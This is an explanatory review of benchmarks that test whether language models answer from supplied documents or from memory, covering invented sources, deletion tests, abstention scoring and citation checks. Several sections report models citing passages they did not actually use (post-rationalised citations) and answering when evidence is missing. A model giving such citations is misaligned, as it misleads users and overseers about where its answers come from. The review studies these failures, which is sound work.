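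*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* shows how much opposite instructions can change the results. When told to answer 100 questions using only a false document, all five models tested followed the document essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 7.6%, and DeepSeek-V3 70.8%. Testers using the same questions and documents could therefore conclude that GPT-5.5 relies on its source nearly always or hardly ever, depending on the instructions they gave it.

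A score for reliance on the source thus partly reflects the wording of the instruction. To compare two models, a tester has to give both the same wording, and anyone reading the results needs to see it.

However, a model's prior knowledge can affect its answers even when the instruction excludes it. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to answer from a passage and ignore their own beliefs. GPT-5.2 still scored about 31 points lower when the passage contained an implausible claim than when the passage agreed with the model's beliefs. Models also vary in how well they follow such instructions, as the large difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3 in the other study shows.

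### How far to trust the results

Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and labelled the replies, so a mistake about a question could also lead it to mislabel the replies. Lai and Huang had GPT-5.1 label 200 replies independently, and the two models agreed on 92.0%. The models agreed on 99.4% of another 6,314 replies, but Gemini had labelled 5,997 of those "Follow", so most were probably easy to label. GPT-5.1 was also one of the models tested, and 902 of the replies were its own.

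No person checked the labels. In the original TiEBe study, DeepSeek-V3 disagreed with a human marker on 11.5% of 200 answers. Sun and colleagues warn that when a passage contradicts what a judge knows, that knowledge can bias its marking. Errors like these could change an adoption rate by several percentage points but are unlikely to account for an increase of 53 points. The smaller differences and the results for true passages deserve more caution.

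FutureBench classifies items as known or unknown from a single answer to each question, but a model may guess correctly once and fail the next time. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about different cultures, found a wide gap between the best and worst of a model's repeated answers to the same question. Sun and colleagues applied a stricter test, counting a fact as known only if the model answered several wordings of the question consistently and rejected the alternative. FutureBench's simpler test is easier to repeat on new models. Misclassified items probably make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the real difference between them may be larger.

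The models are also older than today's strongest, so the exact percentages are out of date, but newer models still adopt false answers. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on multiple-choice questions that every model could answer reliably without a document. When given a document supporting a wrong option, the models chose that option more often than not on every set of questions except FaithEval's, whose false claims are easier to recognise.

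Luo and colleagues also asked for a short justification with each answer, and only about a third of the replies pointed out the conflict. Gemini and two other models mentioned it more often in their reasoning, which users often don't see, than in the justification. FutureBench's prompts allow only the final answer, so a reply of "Julian Castro" doesn't show whether the model detected a conflict between the passage and its prior knowledge.

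## Questions on documents the model has not read

When a test gives a model a false passage about a real event, the answer can also depend on what the model learned about the event in training. Testers can avoid this by asking about text that could not have been in the training data, on subjects the data does not cover. They can also choose a model whose training data is public and search the data to see what it contains. Both methods are harder than they sound, partly because a new document can repeat facts that were in the training data.

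### Invented facts

Basmov and colleagues invented the Zogloxians because they think a real subject distorts a reading test. Prior knowledge can raise the score when it agrees with the passage and lower it when it doesn't. The invented names in the Czech and Slovak study served a similar purpose.

Most of the 2024 study examines what else the models misread when they had no prior knowledge to draw on. The researchers wrote six versions of each of their 50 statements and kept the same question for all six. In the slightly shortened example below, the question is "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" Only the plain statement answers it, so the correct response to the other five is "None".

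| Version | Statement | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | Nearly perfect |
| Negated | The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights. | Well, except for Mixtral |
| Unlikely | It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | Worse in most cases, especially LLaMA 2 and Mixtral |
| Possible | The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights. | Much worse |
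| Condition | If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, their society might have been fairer. | Much worse |
| Consequence | In a progressive society, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights. | Much worse |

About 95% of ChatGPT's errors on the last five versions came from ignoring the qualification and answering as if the statement were plain.

Developers have long since replaced all the models in the study, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The instructions may also have caused some of the errors. One ChatGPT prompt asked for the "shortest possible answer", and the LLaMA 2 prompt asked for the words that best answered the question. Neither left room for a hedged answer such as "perhaps women's rights", which a sensible person might give for the fourth statement. Scores rose when the researchers told the models to ignore their own knowledge, and for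 most models they rose again when a second prompt asked whether the text contained evidence for the answer, but scores were still well short of perfect.

The researchers then ran the same six versions on real subjects, and these results best support their argument. For example, bigos is a Polish stew, but neither "Bigos could have been a stew" nor "Bigos could have been a cake" establishes what it is, so a model should reply "None" to both. On possible and conditional statements like these, the models did worse than with invented subjects when the statement matched their knowledge, and most did better when it conflicted with their knowledge.

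The models probably did better only because they tended to refuse when a statement clashed with what they remembered, whatever its wording. When a plain statement was false, for instance, 93% of their errors were refusals, although the statement contained the answer. Refusing is correct for "could have been a cake", so a tester who used only false statements would have overestimated how well the models understood "could have". LLaMA 2 was the exception, because it more often replied with the remembered fact.

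Historical sources contain many counterfactual sentences. A defeated general may write that he would have won the battle if he had brought more cavalry, and a model that ignores the "would have" will wrongly conclude that he won.

### Invented documents

*RepLiQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024) uses whole invented documents, a harder test than a single invented sentence. ServiceNow, the software company where most of the researchers worked, hired a contractor whose 80 to 90 writers in India invented 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each. The writers earned 400 rupees per document and covered 17 topics, including local politics, company policies and regional folklore. They used random name generators to avoid real people and places. One document describes a ransomware attack on Greenfield University on 15 October 2023.

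The researchers asked for questions that nobody could answer without the document. Software summarised each document, and one group of annotators wrote five questions from the summary alone. They had to name people and events in full so that each question applied to only one document. A second group answered the questions from the full text, without using outside knowledge, and copied out the paragraph that contained the answer. Because the question writers never saw the full text, about a fifth of the 89,770 questions had no answer in it. The researchers expected this and made "unanswerable" the correct response to those questions.

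Monteiro and colleagues tested 18 models on the first fifth of the collection. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that comes with Wikipedia articles. The table gives recall, the percentage of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's reply.

| Model | RepLiQA, with document | RepLiQA, without | TriviaQA, with article | TriviaQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
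| GPT-4o | 60.9 | 8.6 | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.0 | 34.7 | 81.0 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.4 | 16.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Mistral Large | 72.3 | 26.5 | 86.8 | 88.1 |

On TriviaQA, the articles made almost no difference, and GPT-4o did better without them. On RepLiQA, GPT-4o scored 52 points higher with the document. The RepLiQA scores without documents leave out the unanswerable questions, so the two columns may not cover exactly the same questions, but that could not explain such a large gap.

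GPT-3.5's recall score of 34.7 without any document is high partly because long replies contain more words that might match. On F1, which also penalises surplus words, GPT-3.5 scored 11.8 and GPT-4o 10.1.

Some questions were also easy to guess. One asks what the banshee is an omen of in countryside folklore, and the answer is death, as in real Irish folklore. Another asks what a Dr. Moreno noted about lack of sleep and mental health. The writers invented Dr. Moreno but gave him an ordinary medical opinion, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that he had linked poor sleep to depression and anxiety. Anyone inventing a historical source can make the same mistake, for example by having a fictional mill owner complain about the price of cotton.

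Monteiro and colleagues conclude that models tend to rely more on memory than on the documents they receive, because every model scored higher on TriviaQA than on RepLiQA. The difference in scores is weak evidence for this. TriviaQA answers are usually names or short phrases, while many RepLiQA answers are full sentences, and a model loses marks for giving the right answer in different words. Comparing the same questions with and without the document avoids this problem, and on RepLiQA that comparison shows that the models use the documents a great deal.

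Another weakness is that a language model may have written some of the documents, which could make their contents easier for other models to guess. The contractor told the researchers that its writers had not used language models, but 25 documents end with a note that the conclusion was left out at the user's request. The writers' instructions contain no such request, and the notes look very much like chatbot output. About 130 other documents contain unfilled blanks, such as "[Region]". The researchers ran the collection through a program that detects machine-written text, but the results were inconclusive.

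### How long a document stays unseen

To delay contamination, Monteiro and colleagues divided the collection into five sets and planned to publish them one at a time between June 2024 and June 2025. They treated the first set as possibly leaked even before they published it, because they had sent its documents to the companies whose commercial models they tested. The licence allows anyone to train on the documents, but the researchers ask people not to.

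The last release was about 18 months ago, so developers could have trained any recent model on the entire collection. The model may still not remember it, because models often fail to retain facts that appear only a few times in their training data, and few websites are likely to repeat the story of Greenfield University. Asking the questions again without the documents is a better way to tell whether a leak matters than checking the release date.

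The staged release also made it possible to check whether a model had trained on a published set. The researchers had assigned documents to the sets at random within each topic, so the sets should be about equally difficult. If a model answering without the documents did much better on a published set than on an unpublished one, it had probably trained on the published set. The check works only while at least one set is unpublished, and the schedule calls for publishing them all.

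Some testers use new material instead. *OKBench* uses news from the previous 24 hours, although its human checkers found a few questions that older knowledge could answer, such as when the boxer George Foreman was born. For the CL-bench benchmark, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts invent material, alter real material or find obscure material. GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks when given this material and 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks without it.

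### Questions from a newly digitised letter

Archives hold a huge amount of text that nobody has ever put online, and this is a good source of unseen documents. Writing questions about it by hand takes a long time. Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025), in *YourBench*, describe free software that writes them automatically from any documents the user supplies. Suppose an archive has just transcribed this letter, which is invented:

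> Harwich, 3 November 1811. The *Prudence* came in on Friday with her foremast gone and eleven sick. Captain Vail wished to land them at once, but the surgeon kept them aboard until the fever should declare itself. I have sent out bread and forty blankets. Had the wind served, she would have gone on to Yarmouth. J. Orrin, to the Transport Board.

YourBench first converts the document to plain text and describes any pictures in words. It splits a long document into pieces, starting a new piece when the subject seems to change or the current one gets too long. Orrin's letter would probably stay whole. A language model then summarises the document, so a question about one piece can take account of the rest.

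Next, several language models each receive the summary and a piece of the text. They write questions of different types and levels of difficulty, each with an answer and an exact supporting quotation. The software uses more than one model because each tends to write some kinds of question more than others. It then checks the quotations and merges questions that are nearly the same. A merged question counts for more in the final score because several models wrote questions about the same point.

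To check a quotation, the software compares it with every stretch of the source and keeps the highest score:

score = 2*L* / (*q* + *s*)

Here *q* is the number of characters in the quotation, *s* is the number in the stretch of source, and *L* is the number that appear in both in the same order. A perfect copy scores 1. If an answer has several quotations, the software averages their scores. It keeps only questions that score above 0.85.

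Suppose a model misquotes the letter as "twelve sick". The quotation and the real phrase, "eleven sick", have 11 characters each and share 9, so the score is 18/22, or 0.82, and the software discards the question. But if the model quotes "with her foremast gone and twelve sick", both versions have 38 characters and share 36. The score is 72/76, or 0.95, and the software keeps the question despite the wrong number. The threshold has to allow for small copying errors, and a wrong number in a long quotation lowers the score about as little as one of those errors does.

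The formula also ignores the answer. All the questions in the next table would pass, but only the first is sound.

| Question | Model's answer | Quotation | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did Orrin send to the ship? | Bread and forty blankets | "I have sent out bread and forty blankets" | None |
| Who kept the sick aboard? | Captain Vail | "Captain Vail wished to land them at once" | The surgeon did, against the captain's wishes |
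| Where did the *Prudence* go after Harwich? | Yarmouth | "she would have gone on to Yarmouth" | The wind prevented it, and the letter does not give her next port |
| How many people were sick? | Twelve | "with her foremast gone and twelve sick" | There were eleven |
| Which country was Britain fighting in November 1811? | France | "3 November 1811" | A model can answer without the letter |

The third question repeats the Zogloxian problem, but this time the model writing the test made the mistake. A tester who used this question would mark the correct reply wrong.

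Shashidhar and colleagues had 20 trained annotators check 2,000 of the questions, with three people rating each one. A question was valid if it was clear, made sense and could be answered from the text alone. About 85% passed, but the rate depended on which model had written the questions. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 96%, but its questions were also among the least varied, and a model can easily write valid questions by sticking to simple ones.

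About one question in seven was therefore still faulty after the automatic checks, which is too many for a test of whether models read carefully. An archive using the software would need someone to read each question alongside the letter and confirm that the quotation supports the answer. This is still much quicker than writing the questions from scratch.

The archive should also ask the questions without the letter, because a letter can be new to the web while its contents are not. A naval historian may have described the *Prudence* in a book, or the Transport Board's copy may already be online. The same problem affects a test by Shashidhar and colleagues, who used YourBench to rebuild seven subjects of MMLU, a benchmark whose questions have very likely leaked into training data. The new questions were harder than the originals, but the models' overall ranking stayed the same. The researchers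 call the new questions potentially resistant to contamination. However, the software wrote them from Wikipedia pages, which developers routinely use for training, so the facts may be in the training data even if the wording is not.

They also collected 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025, so that models of the time could not have trained on them. Like the RepLiQA documents, these are now old enough that newer models could have trained on them.

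### Looking up what a model has seen

With most models, a tester can only guess what was in the training data. An exception is nanochat, a family of small models that was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of about 97 million educational web pages. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched that collection for the answers to questions from SQuAD, which comes with Wikipedia paragraphs, and Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches.

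For each question, they retrieved the 100 pages that best matched it and searched them for the exact answer. Some matches were coincidences. One question asks who won the previous year's college women's basketball championship, and the answer is South Carolina. The search found a page about a different team losing to South Carolina. A language model therefore read the text around each match and judged whether that text answered the question.

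Gu and colleagues treated a question as seen if its answer passed both steps, and as unseen otherwise. This made 66.2% of Natural Questions and 70.9% of SQuAD seen. To check the sorting, they asked a nanochat model the unseen questions without any passage. It correctly answered only 0.8% of those from Natural Questions and 1.5% of those from SQuAD, so the search probably missed few answers.

Without a passage, even the largest nanochat models answered only about 28% of the seen Natural Questions correctly. They did more than twice as well when the answer appeared on over 50 pages as when it appeared on five or fewer. The smallest models recalled almost nothing, however common the answer was. Finding an answer in the training data is therefore poor evidence that a model knows it, although searching the data is a good way to identify what a model cannot know.

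Gu's group then gave the models the original SQuAD paragraphs, which contain the answers to both the seen and the unseen questions. If the models had relied only on the paragraphs, one might expect similar scores on both sets. One of the largest models got 72.1% of the seen questions right and 61.0% of the unseen ones. The other models also did better on the seen questions, except for one of the smallest, which could barely answer any. Gu and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge helps a model even when it has the text.

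This is plausible, but the 11-point gap probably overstates the effect, because an answer counted as correct only if it contained the exact reference answer. When another language model judged the answers by meaning instead, the tested model scored 77.9% and 73.7%, a gap of about 4 points.

The questions were not assigned to the two groups at random, and the groups also differ in ways unrelated to training. An answer that appears word for word on a web page is likely to be short and common, such as a date or a famous name. A long or oddly phrased answer is less likely to turn up in the search and is also harder to reproduce exactly. This difference may explain some of the remaining 4 points.

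### When a familiar passage changes

The passage itself can also be familiar to a model. For *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, researchers took passages from six benchmarks and found other versions of them in Wikipedia's edit histories. They chose eight models with public training data and at most 13 billion parameters, and measured how similar each version was to the article the model had trained on. They dropped any question that a model could answer without a passage.

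Accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the version in the training data. For example, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model got 71.1% of BoolQ's yes-or-no questions right when the passage was almost the same as in training and 12.5% when it was very different. Asking the models to reason step by step did not prevent the decline. The decline was smaller on benchmarks that called for more reasoning.

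A score of 12.5% is far below chance, and the filtering probably explains it. The researchers kept only questions that the model got wrong without a passage, so a model that ignored the passage and repeated its first answer would score zero. The low score suggests that the model mostly gave the answers it would have given without the passage. The score may also rest on few examples, because most edits to Wikipedia are small and few passages change that much.

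The edits could have made the passages worse or removed the evidence needed to answer the questions. To check, the researchers had doctoral students answer a sample of questions from four of the benchmarks. The students' accuracy did not fall consistently as the passages changed, so damaged passages are unlikely to explain the whole decline. But the models were small, so the experiment cannot show whether today's strongest models have the same problem.

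If models read familiar documents more accurately, the passage-free test misses part of what prior knowledge contributes. A model might be unable to answer a question about the Declaration of Independence without the text, yet read the text more accurately because it appeared thousands of times in the training data. The model's score on famous documents would then be a poor guide to how well it would read an unfamiliar one, such as Orrin's letter.

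### What invented history leaves out

The main objection to invented sources is that they leave a historian very little to do. One sentence contains everything there is to know about the Zogloxians, so a reader cannot place them in their time or check the claim against another source. The RepLiQA documents are longer, but most of the questions can be answered with a fact from a single paragraph. A high score on either test is good evidence that a model can extract information from a text, but weak evidence that it could work out why Joseph Warren professed loyalty to the king after the fighting at Lexington.

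Testers could add a second invented letter, in which the surgeon of the *Prudence* blames Captain Vail for the delay, to give the reader two accounts to compare. CL-bench goes further, and its material includes the laws and past court cases of a fictional country. But an invented country has only the history its author wrote down, while a historian reading about a real port in 1811 can draw on what other people have learned about ships, fevers and the war, including things the test's designer never thought of.

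A real but unpublished letter is a reasonable compromise. The model cannot have seen the text, but its knowledge of the period still applies. If Orrin's letter were real, a tester could ask who kept the sick aboard and why that person might have been cautious. The first part depends on the letter, while the second also requires some knowledge of how fevers such as typhus spread from ships to ports. A marker should therefore score the two parts separately. A model that explains the danger well but names Captain Vail has useful background knowledge but has misread the letter.

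## Deleting the decisive evidence and asking for a citation

A tester can also find out which part of a document a model uses by deleting one statement and leaving the rest, as in the version of the Baltimore report without its decisive sentence. In the invented letter from Harwich, the tester could delete the clause about the surgeon keeping the sick aboard the *Prudence* and then ask who kept them there. The model should abstain. If it answers "the surgeon", the answer must have come from memory, a guess or a clue the tester missed.

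A model is quite likely to guess this answer, because surgeons handled fever cases. The number of blankets Orrin sent would be a better detail to delete and ask about, since nobody is likely to guess forty. The tester should also ask the question with the full letter. The two versions then differ by only a few words, whereas a model wrote FutureBench's insufficient passages separately.

### Puzzles with one line missing

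In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) ran this test on 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives lines in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and solvers work out enough of the language to translate new phrases. The designers intend the puzzles to be solvable without outside knowledge.

One puzzle has six lines of Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist texts. Only the third, *samano tathāgato hoti* ("The philosopher is enlightened"), contains *hoti*, the word for "is". Two of the eight questions involve that word, so deleting the line should make both unanswerable.

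The researchers' Question Damage Score counts such questions for each line *j*:

*D*(*j*) = the number of questions that need at least one word found only in line *j*

A question needs a word if the word appears in the puzzle's lines and also in the question or its official answer. The third Pali line scores 2. The same calculation works on a short historical source, such as this invented harbour record:

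> (1) The *Swallow* landed forty barrels of flour on Monday. (2) Captain Dunn sold the flour to the garrison. (3) The clerk signed for forty barrels landed on Monday.

| Question | Answer | Needed words found in only one sentence | Sentence it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many barrels came ashore on Monday? | Forty | None | None |
| Who sold the flour? | Captain Dunn | "sold", "Captain", "Dunn" | 2 |
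| Who bought the flour? | The garrison | "garrison" | 2 |

Sentence 2 scores 2, and the other sentences score 0. Deleting sentence 1 removes the ship's name, but none of the questions are about it, and sentence 3 repeats the number of barrels. A tester would therefore delete sentence 2 and expect a careful model to answer "forty" to the first question and abstain on the others.

Matching words is a crude way to find what a question depends on. If the clerk had signed for "two score barrels", word matching would treat the first question as unanswerable without sentence 1, although a reader could still work out the number. If a fourth sentence mentioned that the garrison drilled on Tuesday, "garrison" would appear twice, and word matching would miss that the question about the buyer depends on sentence 2, the only one that records the sale. Majmudar and Filatova describe their word matching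 as a first approximation that other testers can replace. For historical prose, listing the facts in each sentence and matching those would be better.

In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one line had a score above zero. The researchers made two versions of every puzzle, one missing a randomly chosen line and one missing the highest-scoring line. They told three models to use only the information in the puzzle and to reply "N/A" to any question they could not solve. They also tried the puzzles with no example lines.

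| Model | Score, original | Score, highest-scoring line deleted | Score, no lines | Abstentions on 106 altered puzzles | Abstentions only after a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 40.6% | 17.3% | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 29.3% | 15.1% | 30 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 66.2% | 27.0% | 6 | 2 |

The small drops in score are expected, because one deletion usually damages only a few of a puzzle's questions. Claude abstained most, but its 21 new abstentions were split almost evenly between random deletions (10) and targeted ones (11), so they had little to do with whether the missing line mattered. However, these figures count abstentions by puzzle, so they may miss cases where a model correctly replied "N/A" to the damaged questions and answered the rest.

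Majmudar and Filatova also asked each model to judge whether the original answers were still valid for the altered puzzles. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini judged an altered version unsolvable but scored at least as well on it as on the original. It scored higher on seven of those, including a Cherokee puzzle on which its score rose from 70% to 90%.

Some of these cases are weak evidence. The models tried each version only once, so a small rise in score could be chance, and an equal score may only mean that Gemini failed the same questions twice. For example, it scored zero on every version of a puzzle in Saisiyat, a language of Taiwan. The perfect scores are stronger evidence. With the highest-scoring line removed, Gemini answered every question correctly in the Estonian, Welsh and Swedish puzzles, even though it had judged all three unsolvable. It had almost certainly learned much of these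 languages in training.

On the Pali puzzle, Gemini scored 88%, or seven questions out of eight, both before and after the deletion, so it must have got at least one of the two damaged questions right. One asks for a translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*. The puzzle supplies the words for king, village and god, so a solver who had never seen *hoti* could reasonably guess "The king is the god of the village". The other question requires the solver to write *hoti*, which would be very hard to guess. The published scores do not show which of them Gemini got right, and the researchers do not claim to separate memory from inference.

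They warn that the score can't be interpreted when a model's prior knowledge overlaps with the content of the task. This overlap is often present in history, as with the number of survivors in the Senate's report on the *Titanic*.

### Crediting the switch

A model that always abstains would score perfectly on questions whose decisive evidence has been deleted. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with PFaithBench, a benchmark of 3,344 items. Each item pairs a question with two passages, one sufficient to answer it and one insufficient. One question asks when Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The sufficient passage refers to "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852", and the insufficient one leaves out the state and the date.

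For 1,000 questions that require facts from several passages, the researchers replaced one necessary passage with an irrelevant one. For the other questions, a language model rewrote the passage to remove the answer, and two postgraduate students discarded more than a fifth of the results. About a quarter of the benchmark uses passages that contradict real-world facts. The researchers instructed models to answer only from the context and to reply "I don't know" if it didn't contain the answer.

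| Reply with the date | Reply without the date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1852 | I don't know | Full credit |
| 1870 | I don't know | Credit for switching, but not for the answer |
| 1852 | 1852 | Over-answering, with a correct answer the passage no longer supports |
| 1852 | 1870 | Over-answering, with a wrong answer |
| I don't know | I don't know | Over-abstention |

Zhang and colleagues tested 39 openly available models, counting a model twice if they ran it with step-by-step reasoning both on and off. They counted 35 in which over-answering was more common than over-abstention. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, answered 78.4% of questions correctly with sufficient context and abstained on 82.7% with insufficient context. It did both on only 64.4% of questions, so separate scores would have made it look more reliable than it was.

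Reasoning often made over-answering worse. Qwen3.6-27B answered 27.9% of the questions with insufficient context when reasoning was off and 56.6% when it was on.

The researchers link over-answering to prior knowledge by measuring what they call leakage, the share of questions that a model answers correctly without sufficient context. Every model showed some leakage, and in most families it increased with size, as one would expect if larger models remember more facts.

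But most unsupported answers were wrong. Averaged by model family, only about 15% to 41% were correct. With reasoning on, the Qwen3.5 models over-answered more (46.6% against 35.3%) but leaked slightly less (6.9% against 8.8%). The leakage measure misses some uses of memory. When a passage contradicts real-world facts, the benchmark's "correct" answer is false, so a model that recalls the true answer is marked wrong. Leakage can also include lucky guesses. Prior knowledge probably explains part of the over-answering, and a general tendency to give some answer probably explains much of the rest.

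An abstention can be misleading too. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answerable questions that needed several passages and unanswerable questions that needed only one. The model learned to associate the type of question with the response, and it abstained on 61.7% of single-passage questions even when the passage contained the answer. Training it on answerable and unanswerable versions of each question largely prevented this.

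### Asking where the answer is

A tester can also ask the model to point to the evidence. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, gave models 1,897 questions about 711 English and Chinese PDFs, which averaged about 41 pages. The models received images of the pages. They had to answer each question and give the coordinates of a box around every paragraph, table or figure that supported the answer.

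The researchers used passage-free and deletion tests to build the benchmark. They discarded any question a model could answer without the documents, then hid each piece of evidence in turn and labelled it crucial if a model could no longer answer.

The main measure is Strict Attributed Accuracy. Another model scores the answer out of 5 and also scores the cited regions for relevance, meaning how well they support the answer. A reply passes only if the answer scores at least 4 and either the regions score at least 4 for relevance or their boxes locate at least 60% of the crucial evidence. A box locates a piece of evidence if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover together. The relevance condition lets a model pass by citing a useful passage that the researchers had not marked as crucial.

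| Model | Answer score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |

The first three models look equally good if judged only on their answers. The answer score is an average mark and the strict score is a pass rate, so the gap between the columns is not exactly the share of correct answers with bad citations. But the difference between Gemini and Qwen3.6-Plus is far too large to come from the different scoring methods.

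Ma and colleagues found that badly drawn boxes caused at most 5% of failures, and that models much more often cited the wrong page or the wrong part of a page. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers*, the Gemini 3 models found the right page more than 87% of the time and Qwen3-VL-235B just under 58%. Newspapers and magazines were the hardest documents. Even the top models scored only about 63 on them, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use these models on historical newspapers.

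However, asking for coordinates makes some models look worse than they are. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, tested six open models on 719 of the questions and let them quote their evidence instead. Separate software then matched each quotation to a region of the page. The models located at most 8.1% of the crucial evidence with coordinates and between 25.9% and 46.9% with quotations. The share of correct answers without adequate evidence fell from 82–97% to 39–65%. These figures are still poor, but a historian should probably ask a model for a quotation, which is also easier to check.

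### A correct citation to an unused passage

A citation can be correct even if the model did not use the cited passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany. It may answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree, which they call post-rationalisation. They call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and helped cause it.

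They tested for this by copying words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then asking the question again. They concluded that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model and also checked how often it cited the same passages without the added words. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. The added words led to about one citation in seven on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, but only 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

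This shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the answer came from memory. The altered summary did give the answer a little support.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested memory more directly with the substitution test, changing a number, often a date, throughout the passages. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify still gave the original number. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers had a citation. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim could not distinguish them from answers based on the passages.

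The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger changes to the dates produced higher rates, so the percentages may not apply to today's best models. One model could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, but it still followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

### Deleting the cited sentence

Asking for a citation and deleting the evidence are more informative together. The tester first asks for an answer and a supporting sentence, then deletes the decisive sentence and asks again. For the harbour record, the tester could ask who bought the flour.

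| Reply to the full record | Reply without sentence 2 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The garrison, citing sentence 2 | The record does not name a buyer | The answer depended on sentence 2 |
| The garrison, citing sentence 2 | The garrison, citing sentence 1 | The second answer was a guess or came from memory, and its citation is wrong |
| The garrison, citing sentence 1 | The record does not name a buyer | The model used sentence 2 but cited the wrong one |

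A citation score alone would give the first two models the same mark and fail the third, although the third had used the right evidence. The second reply can also show whether a model keeps the claims that the remaining text supports. In one example, *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) removes the passage about a museum founder's birthplace. The model cites the remaining passage for her identity and adds that the evidence "does not give her birthplace".

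Deletion is less useful when the source repeats itself. Suppose the question is how many barrels came ashore, and sentences 1 and 3 both give the number. If the tester deletes sentence 1, a model that cited it can correctly cite sentence 3 instead. The tester would have to delete both sentences to make the question unanswerable from the source. Abbas and colleagues also point out that deletion measures how much a passage contributes to an answer, which is different from whether the answer came from it.

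A model can pass the deletion test on a famous fact even if its answer comes from memory. It might remember that 706 people survived the *Titanic*, check that the Senate report supports the number, cite the right line, and abstain when the number is deleted. A conflict passage with 706 changed to 760 would help show whether the model takes its answer from the text or from memory. The tester also has to change the number in headings and captions. When Abbas and colleagues first ran their experiment, they left the passages' titles unedited, which roughly doubled the number of answers that seemed to come from memory.

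## Identifying people in Mongol-era sources: the MHER benchmark

Historians who combine records from different places often have to decide whether names in two sources refer to the same person. They may recognise the person, or they may have to compare what each source records about the name. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) turned this problem into a benchmark called Mongol-world Historical Entity Reconciliation (MHER). They asked five models about the same pairs of names with and without evidence from the sources.

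The Mongol Empire suits this kind of test because its people appear in Persian chronicles, Chinese histories, Mongolian texts and the reports of European travellers. Each tradition spelled their names differently, and modern scholars have added more spellings.

### Two women called Oghul Qaimish

Chen and Zhang give the example of two different people whose names both appear as "Oghul Qaimish". They do not say who the two are, but probably mean two women whom historians already take care to distinguish. One was the wife of Güyük Khan, who ruled the empire from 1246 to 1248. She governed as regent after his death and opposed the election of his cousin Möngke, who had her drowned in 1251. The other was one of Möngke's wives and came from the Oirats, a people whose leaders often married into Genghis Khan's family.

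A historian who mistook the two women for one person would conclude that Möngke had drowned his wife. *Marriage, Family and Politics* (2016), an article about the Oirat marriages, includes a note against confusing them. Broadbridge's *Women and the Making of the Mongol Empire* gives them separate index entries, one marked "(Oirat)".

Both women are named Oghul Qaimish, so telling them apart takes other, fairly specific evidence. One married Güyük Khan, and the other was the aunt of his first cousin, an Oirat princess also named Güyük. The description "a relative of Güyük" would therefore fit both women.

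The same woman can also appear under names that look quite different. In the English translation reproduced in Facts and Details' *Mongke Khan's Letter to the King of France*, Möngke calls the regent "Camus", describes her as the wife of "Gukuk Khan", and mentions that she sent the king cloth and a letter after her husband died. A reader comparing only the spellings might well miss the connection, but the marriage and the date make it clear.

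### Building the pairs

Chen and Zhang started from a register of people and the names that sources and scholars use for them. They chose 84 people whose identities they considered settled and paired up the names. Both names belong to the same person in half of the pairs and to different people in the rest. They used a small development set to try out prompts and adjust simple comparison programs, and kept the remaining pairs for the test. Nobody appears in both sets.

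| | Development | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17 | 67 | 84 |
| Pairs of names | 80 | 316 | 396 |
| Pairs that also have evidence | 52 | 108 | 160 |

A program that answers "same" only when two names are identical got 48.4% of the 316 test pairs right, slightly worse than answering "different" every time. The published scores imply that five test pairs have identical names and that all five are pairs of different people. The test is deliberately hard for anyone who relies on spelling, since in a real archive two records with the same name often refer to the same person.

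### Keeping the answer out of the evidence

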